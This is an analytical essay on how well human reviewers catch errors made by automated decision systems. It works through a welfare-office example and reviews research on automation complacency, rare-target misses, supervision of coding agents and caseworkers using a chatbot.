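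The result depends on *M* and *W*, which statistics alone can't supply. Somebody has to decide whether a euro lost by the city matters as much as a euro lost by a tenant, and how to weigh losses that are not in euros. If the city later claims the 200 euros back from a tenant who has spent it, the wrong override harms her too. The article *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* calls the choice of an acceptable error rate a value judgement and argues that public authorities should therefore make their error analysis transparent and understandable.

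### What one caseworker sees

An individual caseworker sees far fewer than a million decisions. Suppose he reviews 40 cases a day, the machine is wrong in 0.5 percent of them, and he catches 5 percent of its errors. On average, he encounters one error every five working days and catches one every hundred, or about one every five months. The errors he misses look to him like correct decisions.

In a year of 220 working days he reads 8,800 files, of which 44 are wrong, and he notices about two. From his experience he would therefore estimate that the software errs once in 4,000 files, when it errs once in 200. The error rate a reviewer experiences is *e × c*, so the smaller the share of errors he catches, the more reliable the software seems to him. About one in nine such caseworkers would go the whole year without catching an error, and could truthfully report that they had not seen the software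 make a mistake.

He also couldn't tell whether the software was changing. If its error rate doubled, he would catch four errors in a year instead of two, which might be chance. Strigini and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. The screening software rarely misses a cancer, and few of the women screened have cancer, so readers may not see enough misses to notice when the software improves. They might keep reading as carefully as before, and the improvement would be a pure gain. This is a fair objection to the idea that every improvement weakens the check, but it holds only if people respond to the errors they see. A caseworker whose manager announces that the new software is ten times as accurate may check its output less carefully without having seen fewer errors.

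### Three hundred clean files

Suppose the city asks an auditor to find the correct answer in 300 randomly chosen files, and she finds no errors. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero, or even very low.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one file is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* files are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest *p* that still gives her clean result at least a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n*, or about 1 percent for 300 files. A machine that gets one file in a hundred wrong would pass her audit about one time in twenty, and it would make about 10,000 errors in a million decisions.

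Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. The approximation is good above about 30 cases. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12% per operation.

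The rule gives an upper limit, and the actual rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5 percent level suggests, and that mixing methods can make comparisons between options incoherent. For instance, the rule would give 1 percent for a program with no errors in 300 files, while simple division would give 0.33 percent for a program with one error in 300, so the second program would look better.

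The rule also requires somebody to establish the correct answer in each file. Three hundred files in which a caseworker merely noticed nothing wrong are much weaker evidence, because the rule then limits only *e × c* to 1 percent. If he catches only 5 percent of errors, *e* could be as high as 20 percent, and he would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding nothing in 300 files.

### A good average and a bad group

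A published error rate can be accurate even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Suppose the software gets 0.5 percent of a million decisions wrong, which makes 5,000 errors. Three percent of the applicants, or 30,000 people, work for firms with unusual payslips, and the software gets 10 percent of their cases wrong, or 3,000. The other 970,000 applicants receive the remaining 2,000 wrong decisions, a rate of about 0.2 percent. An applicant in the small group is almost fifty times as likely to receive a wrong decision as one outside it.

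The auditor's random sample of 300 would include about nine people from this group. The chance that all nine files are correct is nearly 40 percent, and if one is wrong, she will hardly see a pattern in it. If she drew all 300 files from the group, she would find about 30 errors and could not overlook the problem. But to do that, she must already suspect these payslips, and the database must record who the employer is. She also can't check every possible group this way, since a hundred groups would take 30,000 files.

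Averaging over reviewers can hide differences between them, just as averaging over applicants can. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 sets of breast X-rays with and without the screening software. The original trial had found no significant average effect on how many cancers the readers detected. With the software, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The reanalysis was exploratory and divided the readers into these groups after the results were known, so the loss among the six best readers needs confirmation.

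### Cases that are hard for both

In the formula, *c* is the catch rate for the errors that the machine actually makes. An office that estimated *c* by testing its caseworkers on ordinary files would overestimate it if the machine tends to fail on the same files that people find hard.

Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example of how far a hospital could underestimate the cancers that both software and reader miss. The figures are hypothetical, but they consider the orders of magnitude realistic for screening. All the cases are women with cancer, so every error is a missed cancer. Ninety percent of the cancers are easy to detect and 10 percent are difficult. The software misses 7 percent of the easy ones and 41 percent of the difficult ones. When it misses an easy cancer, the reader still recalls the woman 82 percent of the time, but when it misses a difficult one, only 10 percent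 of the time. Averaged over the mix of all cancers, those two recall rates come to about 75 percent. But about two fifths of the cancers the software misses are difficult, so the reader catches only about 54 percent of the software's misses. A hospital that relied on the 75 percent figure would expect 2.6 of every hundred cancers to escape both software and reader, but the actual number would be 4.8.

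The same example shows why improving the machine's average performance may achieve little. Strigini and colleagues consider two improvements, each of which cuts the software's misses of one kind of cancer by 90%.

| Version of the software | Cancers the software misses | Cancers missed in the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved for easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved for difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

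The final figure is higher than the software's own because readers also fail to recall some women whose cancer the software has marked. The improvement for easy cancers more than halves the software's misses, so a buyer who compared only the software would choose it. But it hardly helps anyone, because readers catch easy cancers almost as often when the software misses them as when it marks them.

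If a machine and a person judge each case separately, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the same cases tend to be difficult for both. For example, if the machine fails in 1 percent of cases, the person fails in 10 percent, and the covariance is zero, both fail in 0.1 percent of cases, or 1,000 in a million. If the person fails wherever the machine does, both fail in 1 percent, or 10,000 in a million. The covariance can also be negative, which is useful because each then tends to succeed where the other fails.

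In the trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, the software did worse on the cancers that readers found difficult. The reanalysis counted a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software. That definition guaranteed worse results on difficult cancers for readers but not for the software, which correctly marked only 27 percent of them, compared with 82 percent of the easy ones. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, also seem to share some human difficulties. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that their errors correlated strongly with human errors on a set of forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of studies. Telling the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change these correlations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong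 and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the items. Simply combining the two sets of judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

When people miss the same cancers as the software, the software may have misled them, or those cancers may be harder to detect. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested 20 readers on a set of images with many cancers that the software had missed. The readers recalled 81 percent of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, but only 21 percent of those in images where it had marked nothing. Another 19 readers, who saw the images without the software's output, recalled 90 percent and 46 percent of the same two groups of cancers, so much of the gap came from the cancers themselves. But the second set of readers still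 recalled more than twice as many of the cancers in the unmarked images, which suggests that the missing marks also misled people. The researchers had not assigned readers to the two conditions at random. Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on an X-ray, and leaving those out narrowed the difference to 54 percent without the software's output against 33 percent with it.

If a caseworker in the city's office checks against the same outdated register or wrong manual that caused the errors, his catch rate for them is zero, however careful he is.

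### Numbers an agency seldom has

An agency normally knows how many decisions it made and can count the overrides. But the number of overrides is *n*[*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*], which gives one equation with three unknowns, *e*, *c* and *f*. Suppose the city counts 4,000 overrides in a million decisions. Each of the following combinations would produce that count.

| Machine error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Wrong decisions left |
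|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 40% | 0 | 6,000 |
| 8% | 5% | 0 | 76,000 |
| 0 | no errors to catch | 0.4% | 4,000 |

Of the three unknowns, *f* is the easiest to estimate. The overrides are already on file, so the city can have someone determine the correct answer for a few hundred of them and count how many were mistakes. To estimate *e*, the city needs correct answers for a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody questioned.

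The catch rate is the hardest to estimate because the city first has to find enough of the machine's errors and then look up what caseworkers did with them. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it would need to know the correct answer in about 20,000 cases to find 100 errors, and its estimate of *c* could still be off by ten percentage points either way. Alberdi and colleagues had the same problem in screening. The original trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few for their purpose, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases that included 20 such cancers. But people may read differently when errors or cancers are far more common than in their daily work.

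Planners of such systems therefore often have to assume a catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme for the US food assistance programme in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. It assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect and that staff successfully correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged, so 64 percent of detectable errors are corrected. When the simulation raises the staff correction rate from 60 to 100 percent, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target for payment errors rises from 17 to 21 if staff review only what the AI flags, and from 24 to 27 if they also carry out ordinary reviews. Testing a range is good practice, but it can't show which value is true. Even if the AI flagged every error it can detect, there would still be other types of error that only ordinary reviews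 can find.

Error rates for small groups and the overlap between human and machine failures are probably even less well known. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit that compares the errors of clinicians and language models on the same cases. It notes that a hospital can run the audit only where it can establish the correct answers, and would have to repeat it after every change to the software. As far as its authors know, current reporting standards don't require hospitals to publish such a comparison. To estimate the loss from a missed error, the city would have to find out what happened to people after it refused them, including those who never appealed.

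## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they can compute a catch rate, which an agency can rarely do. For more than thirty years they have hidden faults in simulated cockpits, pictures of luggage and, recently, computer programs, and counted how many of the faults people found. Most of these experiments support the claim that people overlook the failures of a machine that usually works. In another group of experiments, however, people overruled machines that were right.

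### Gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) is the best-known of these studies. It tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. In the first, participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. The system corrected either 14 or 9 of them, and participants had to notice and correct the rest. The number it corrected stayed the same for some participants and switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes for others. People with the constant system found about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for people with the changing system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

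In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They found nearly all the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied. So the faults were easy to see for anyone who was looking, which is the main reason to think that people in the first experiment missed them because they were busy steering and managing fuel.

The result is weaker support for the argument about reliable machines than it may seem. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and some people in the constant group had an unreliable system that missed 7 of every 16 faults. Even the better system missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas the city's caseworker encounters only about one error a week.

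Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their automatic system failed only once, either early or late in a half-hour session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing the failure, and fewer people noticed it late in the session than early. Each session produced only one hit or miss, so such an experiment needs many participants to give precise results. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, raised the system's reliability well above the levels used in 1993. They found that people trusted a more reliable system more, and they found more direct evidence that people monitor such a system less well, especially when the display is demanding to read.

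Experiments like these led Parasuraman and Manzey to link complacency to workload in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they conclude that expertise offers no protection. They also conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects both individuals and teams. A second signature on the cleaner's refusal may therefore add less protection than the city expects. But the conclusion about training seems a little too strong if it covers every kind of training, since experiencing missed alarms made Bahner and colleagues' participants rely less on alarms.

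### Rare targets in pictures

Classic vigilance experiments use signals that soon disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts them with medical screening, where an image stays on view until the expert decides to move on. A benefit file also stays on screen, so a caseworker's task partly resembles searching X-rays for tumours or weapons. Researchers who study such searches have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect.

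Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported an example Wolfe gave in a talk. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain weapons, a typical participant misses about four of them. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine.

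This could happen because people demand more evidence before reporting a target and because they stop searching sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer real targets, which suggests both changes. Both are reasonable responses to rarity, as Moray and Inagaki would expect of an ideal monitor. A caseworker who has read 200 correct files might likewise see a slightly odd total and decide that it isn't worth a telephone call.

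Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They proposed that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to each search 1,400 pictures for tools. Half could press another key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed at first, correction possible | Missed after corrections |
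|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, they caught most of the rare tools they had first missed. People who had no correction key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the search itself had often succeeded and that a habit of answering "absent" had caused the error.

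The experiment doesn't show that the prevalence effect disappears once people can correct their answers. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but only ten people had the correction key, so the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real effect. Participants also answered in less than three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and are therefore unlikely to make many slips of this kind. A caseworker with four minutes per file is more like the radiologist. But he may still remember, two files later, that the cleaner's payslip looked strange, so it would help if the city held letters back until the evening.

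Later research mostly supported Wolfe and colleagues. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that a habit of pressing the same key can explain the effect in some circumstances, but calls the effect very robust and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also produced more false alarms. Slowing people down did not help, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation.

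The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their daily work than in this session. Because the cases were the same, the difference can't be due to harder images, though people may also read differently when they know they are in a study.

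Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, participants did not miss more targets when targets were rare, even if they were novices. The task may have been too easy to show the effect, since participants made few errors overall. An easy task could also explain why people in the flight simulation found almost every fault when they had nothing else to do.

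Some kinds of target are much rarer than targets in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of 78 such items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these only 27 percent of the time, but found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff, who had argued in 2007 that people rarely miss rare targets, now said that players seemed to give low priority to items they hardly ever saw. In the city's office, a caseworker might learn to spot misread digits, which turn up every few weeks, but still overlook holiday money that the software has counted twice, which he sees once in two years. The average catch rate would then hide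 a much lower rate for cleaners.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of the pictures. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, whereas Grier et al. had blamed the strain of concentrating. The two explanations may be compatible, since a picture that stays on the screen leaves more room for daydreaming than a signal that is about to vanish. A rest would more obviously help a strained caseworker than a bored one.

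All these results concern pictures. A caseworker comparing the income on a payslip with the income on a screen knows where to look, which should make his task easier. But some errors in files aren't visible in any one place, and he can find them only by working out the correct answer.

### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this second kind by asking 36 people to supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs on request. Participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every task the agent wrote a small piece of software, which participants could read, edit, try out or ask the agent about. Before handing it over, they had to run a set of automatic checks, which the code had to pass.

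One task in each round had correct code. Another had a visible failure, in which the code failed the checks and a comment explained why. The third had a silent defect, in which the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, the software had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored the refunds. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal the fault. In another task, the software had to combine overlapping classes in the same room, but the faulty version also combined classes that merely followed one another.

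Participants found and repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They repaired the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts and the error with consecutive classes in 1 of 12, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Programming experience seemed to help. Beginners repaired about 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers about 57 percent, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

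In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79 percent), participants rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was hardly higher for repaired defects (4.30) than for missed ones (4.12), so the ratings would have given a manager almost no help in deciding which code to check again.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. The same person tended to give a higher rating on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, and ratings averaged 3.49 when participants missed the defect, compared with 4.14 when they repaired it. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were not more thorough than others. An office could perhaps use such ratings to compare one caseworker's checking on different days, but not to compare caseworkers with each other.

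Most participants had not simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened next:

- In 23 tasks people checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5 tasks they tested for a plausible problem that had nothing to do with the defect.
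- In 5 more they produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4 they recognised the defect and failed to repair it.
- In 26 they tested for the right problem, understood the result and repaired the code.

They repaired the remaining two defects without a test aimed at the problem, for example by reading and editing the code. So a record that somebody had looked at the code, or even tested it, would not have distinguished most of the successes from the failures. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This suggests that time matters, but finding a defect also creates work, so success may have caused some of the extra minutes.

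Complacency explains only part of this. Some people stopped when the checks passed, and one told the researchers that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But someone who tests for the wrong problem, or misreads the right result, may be working hard, so telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much. The same is true of a caseworker who adds up the cleaner's income twice but never wonders whether the travel money should be included.

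Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people check more carefully afterwards. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the defect came directly after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that one success by the agent is enough to put people at ease again.

The samples are too small to support much of this. The 11 tasks in the second group came from only six people, and two more repairs would have raised its repair rate from 9 to 27 percent. The two groups also faced different defects, although the difference in repair rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The published totals also don't quite agree. Together the two groups repaired 13 of 35 defects, or 37 percent, but the paper gives 40 percent for all silent defects that came after a visible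 failure.

A brief rise in alertness after a failure also doesn't obviously explain why performance later fell to 9 percent. Participants repaired about 39 percent of the defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so their performance should return to about that level once the alertness fades. Perhaps a correct task after a failure is especially reassuring, or these six people were weaker programmers or unlucky. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and say that larger studies should vary the timing.

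The repair rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown participants the results of their first three solutions. One participant said afterwards that a failure had made them suspect a trap. Participants checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. This suggests that people can learn from being told what they missed, although they may also just have had more practice. Caseworkers seldom receive such results. Even after seeing their results, participants were almost as confident as before when they missed a defect.

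Programming differs from benefits work in ways that affect both how many errors people catch and how confident they feel. These participants had a full list of requirements and could run the code with any figures they liked, so they could find a defect in minutes. The caseworker can't test how the cleaner's life would go with and without the Saturday job. However, he understands a payslip better than some participants understood the code. The study therefore tells us little about his likely catch rate, but it clearly shows that people can feel sure after checking and still be wrong.

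### People who overrule a better machine

Many experiments find that people reject good advice as well as agreeing too readily, so an office can't solve the problem just by telling them to disagree more. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article draws on a review of research on highly reliable decision aids by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025), and on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Manzey also co-wrote the 2010 review of complacency, so the two concerns don't come from rival camps.

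People usually do better with the machine than without it, but worse than the machine does alone. In one of the article's examples, experienced radiologists diagnosed a type of lung cancer correctly about 60 percent of the time, and an AI system did so about 80 percent of the time. Doctors who used the system did worse than the system alone. The same pattern appeared in other experiments where people matched faces to photographs, screened luggage or tried to recognise fake reviews.

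Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make decisions. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either, presumably because the people could tell more often when the AI was wrong. A welfare office may not know whether this exception applies to it, because it may not know whether its caseworkers or its software are better at a given kind of file.

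In-Mind suggests several likely, but not established, reasons why people overrule a better machine. The person responsible for a decision may want to contribute something and feel uncomfortable merely approving. People also underestimate how accurate such systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and may reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. A simpler explanation requires no bias. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time will often disagree with a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, and usually can't tell when the machine is the one that is wrong.

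An operator can accept too many errors and also reject too many correct outputs. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, while a person working alone would get 250 wrong. When the person reviews the machine's outputs, some of the wrong ones look suspicious, but so do some of the right ones. How many wrong decisions remain depends on how suspicious the person must be before overriding the machine. The figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which people who object more readily catch more errors and also object to more correct outputs.

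| How often the person overrides | Machine errors corrected (of 100) | Correct outputs spoiled (of 900) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rarely | 10 | 18 | 108 |
| Sometimes | 30 | 72 | 142 |
| Often | 50 | 180 | 230 |

The person in the third row shows both patterns. They accepted 70 of the machine's 100 errors, which is over-reliance. They also made 42 more wrong decisions than the machine would have made alone, which is under-reliance. Using the machine still reduced their wrong decisions from 250 to 142. Experimenters could correctly report any of these three results, depending on what they measured.

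The table also shows why changing how much caseworkers trust the machine is a poor remedy. If the office tells them to be more sceptical, they move down the table, correcting more of the machine's errors but making more wrong decisions overall. Telling them to trust the machine more has the opposite effect. The city might still prefer the third row to the first, because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrong override. To correct more errors and also make fewer wrong decisions, caseworkers need to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, for instance by seeing the payslip or hearing from the tenant.

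The two groups of experiments also use different tasks. In the flight simulation, people's attention was elsewhere, but a fault was plain to anyone who looked, so there was little room for mistaken objections. Someone matching faces gives every pair full attention and forms an opinion that may conflict with the machine's answer. People probably rely too much on a machine when it raises no alarm, and too little on its advice when they feel competent to judge the case themselves. A caseworker may do both in one afternoon, approving thirty refusals without opening the payslips and then overriding a correct refusal because he knows the applicant's street and thinks nobody there earns that much.

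In-Mind calls faulty machines an older worry and argues that the more pressing problem now is a person who disagrees with a machine that is right. This is probably correct for average accuracy in the tasks it lists, but overall gains can make the remaining errors harder to notice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, found that most research reports better overall performance with decision aids, but that the new errors these aids can introduce often go unrecognised.

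### What planted errors can measure

A researcher who plants errors can measure the catch rate and also ask people how sure they are before telling them the answer. People were confident about 79 percent of the defects they missed, which a count of overrides could not have revealed. Evans and colleagues showed that researchers can also plant cases in a working hospital, although they needed nine months to insert 100 cases without noticeably raising the proportion with cancer.

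A catch rate for planted errors applies only to errors of that kind. Rates can vary widely between kinds, as they did for two defects in the same experiment, at 1 in 12 and 9 in 12. Finding one kind of target may also not make people better at finding another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), test pictures with known targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the tests contained the same target. If the city plants misread digits, it will learn only whether caseworkers find those. It can't plant an error that it doesn't know about, such as a wrong rule in its own manual.

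Errors are also far more common in laboratory experiments than in reliable systems. A third of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained a silent defect. At a rate of 0.5 percent, they would have needed about 14,200 tasks to get 71 silent defects, and each of the 36 participants would have had to work for more than 50 hours at eight minutes per task. The prevalence effect suggests that people would have missed a larger share of the defects at that rate. Even a 50-hour experiment would be short compared with the months a caseworker spends getting used to software that is nearly always right.

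Low stakes may distort the results in the opposite direction, because people have less reason to check. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, though prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. The catch rate in a real office could therefore be lower than in the laboratory because errors are rarer, or higher because they matter more, and nobody can calculate the net effect from the laboratory figures. The catch rate also depends on who bears the loss. Participants earn a reward for finding a target, but a caseworker earns nothing for finding the error in the cleaner's file, and if he misses it, the cleaner can't pay her rent.

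## Experiments with professionals who decide about people

Most participants in the laboratory experiments watched gauges, searched pictures or tested code. Caseworkers and recruiters know their field and have a person's application in front of them, so they might recognise a wrong output that a student would miss. Several research teams have given people advice about such applications, some of it deliberately wrong or biased, and recorded what they decided. The results differ widely. In one experiment people followed biased advice up to 90 percent of the time, and in another they followed advice hardly more often than chance.

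### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran the experiment whose setting is most like the city's office. They tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average. They don't decide applications, but a client may never apply if her caseworker wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify.

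Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. In one, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. The rules allow this for an elderly client, but not for a younger one who isn't legally disabled. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, modelling them on mistakes that auditors had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed every answer.

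Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions beforehand by collecting answers from language models. Together with experts, they picked the most helpful correct answer to each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions) to 100 percent (none).

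| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Guessing would have been right 20 to 25 percent of the time. Even the poor chatbots helped a little, and the best ones raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. The suggestions did not slow caseworkers down, who spent a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 seconds without. An office that tried such a chatbot would see better answers at the same speed and have good reason to keep it.

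The caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, and the gap was large when it was right more than 90 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 percent correctly. Their mistakes were wrong overrides (the term *f* in the formula for wrong decisions), and a better chatbot can't remove those.

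Some of this gap would appear even without a plateau. On the questions where the researchers could compare correct and wrong suggestions, caseworkers answered correctly 73 percent of the time after a correct suggestion and 18.5 percent after a wrong one. If these rates stay the same, each ten-point increase in the chatbot's accuracy raises the caseworkers' accuracy by only about five and a half points, so they fall further behind as it improves. The published averages suggest that the caseworkers' gains also slow when the chatbot is near its most accurate, but only 17 caseworkers were in the middle range, so it is hard to say where the slowing starts.

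### New mistakes within a better average

To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had used both a correct and a wrong suggestion. They sorted the questions by how well caseworkers without a chatbot had answered them.

| Difficulty | Questions | Correct without chatbot | Correct after a correct suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
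|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, where caseworkers knew least, while wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy ones. Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall on easy questions as about two thirds, but it is 60 percent by the figures in the table. That is still more than half of the caseworkers who would have known the answer giving a wrong one. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but accuracy fell almost as steeply on medium questions.

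Suppose caseworkers answer 1,000 easy questions with a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. Without it, they would answer 750 correctly. With it, they correctly answer about 769 of the 900 questions where its suggestion is right and about 30 of the 100 where it is wrong. The total is about 799, an improvement of almost five percentage points. But they would have answered 75 of those 100 correctly without the chatbot, so it has led to about 45 new mistakes, all affecting clients whom the caseworkers would have advised correctly on their own. Comparing the two totals would not reveal these mistakes.

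The same table shows how accurate a chatbot must be to raise caseworkers' average accuracy. On hard questions it must be right more than about 17 percent of the time, because caseworkers have little accuracy to lose. The threshold is about 56 percent on medium questions and about 81 percent on easy ones, where a correct suggestion adds only 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had developed a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 percent when it had to answer in its own words. If it did no better on easy questions than on the rest, it would hardly help there, or might even do slight harm. It may well do better on easy questions, but an office can't tell from the overall score.

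The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions. The researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots, or between the beginning and the end of the test. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor would have relied less on a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The caseworkers seem to have agreed at a fairly fixed rate, which was too high for the worst chatbots and too low for the best.

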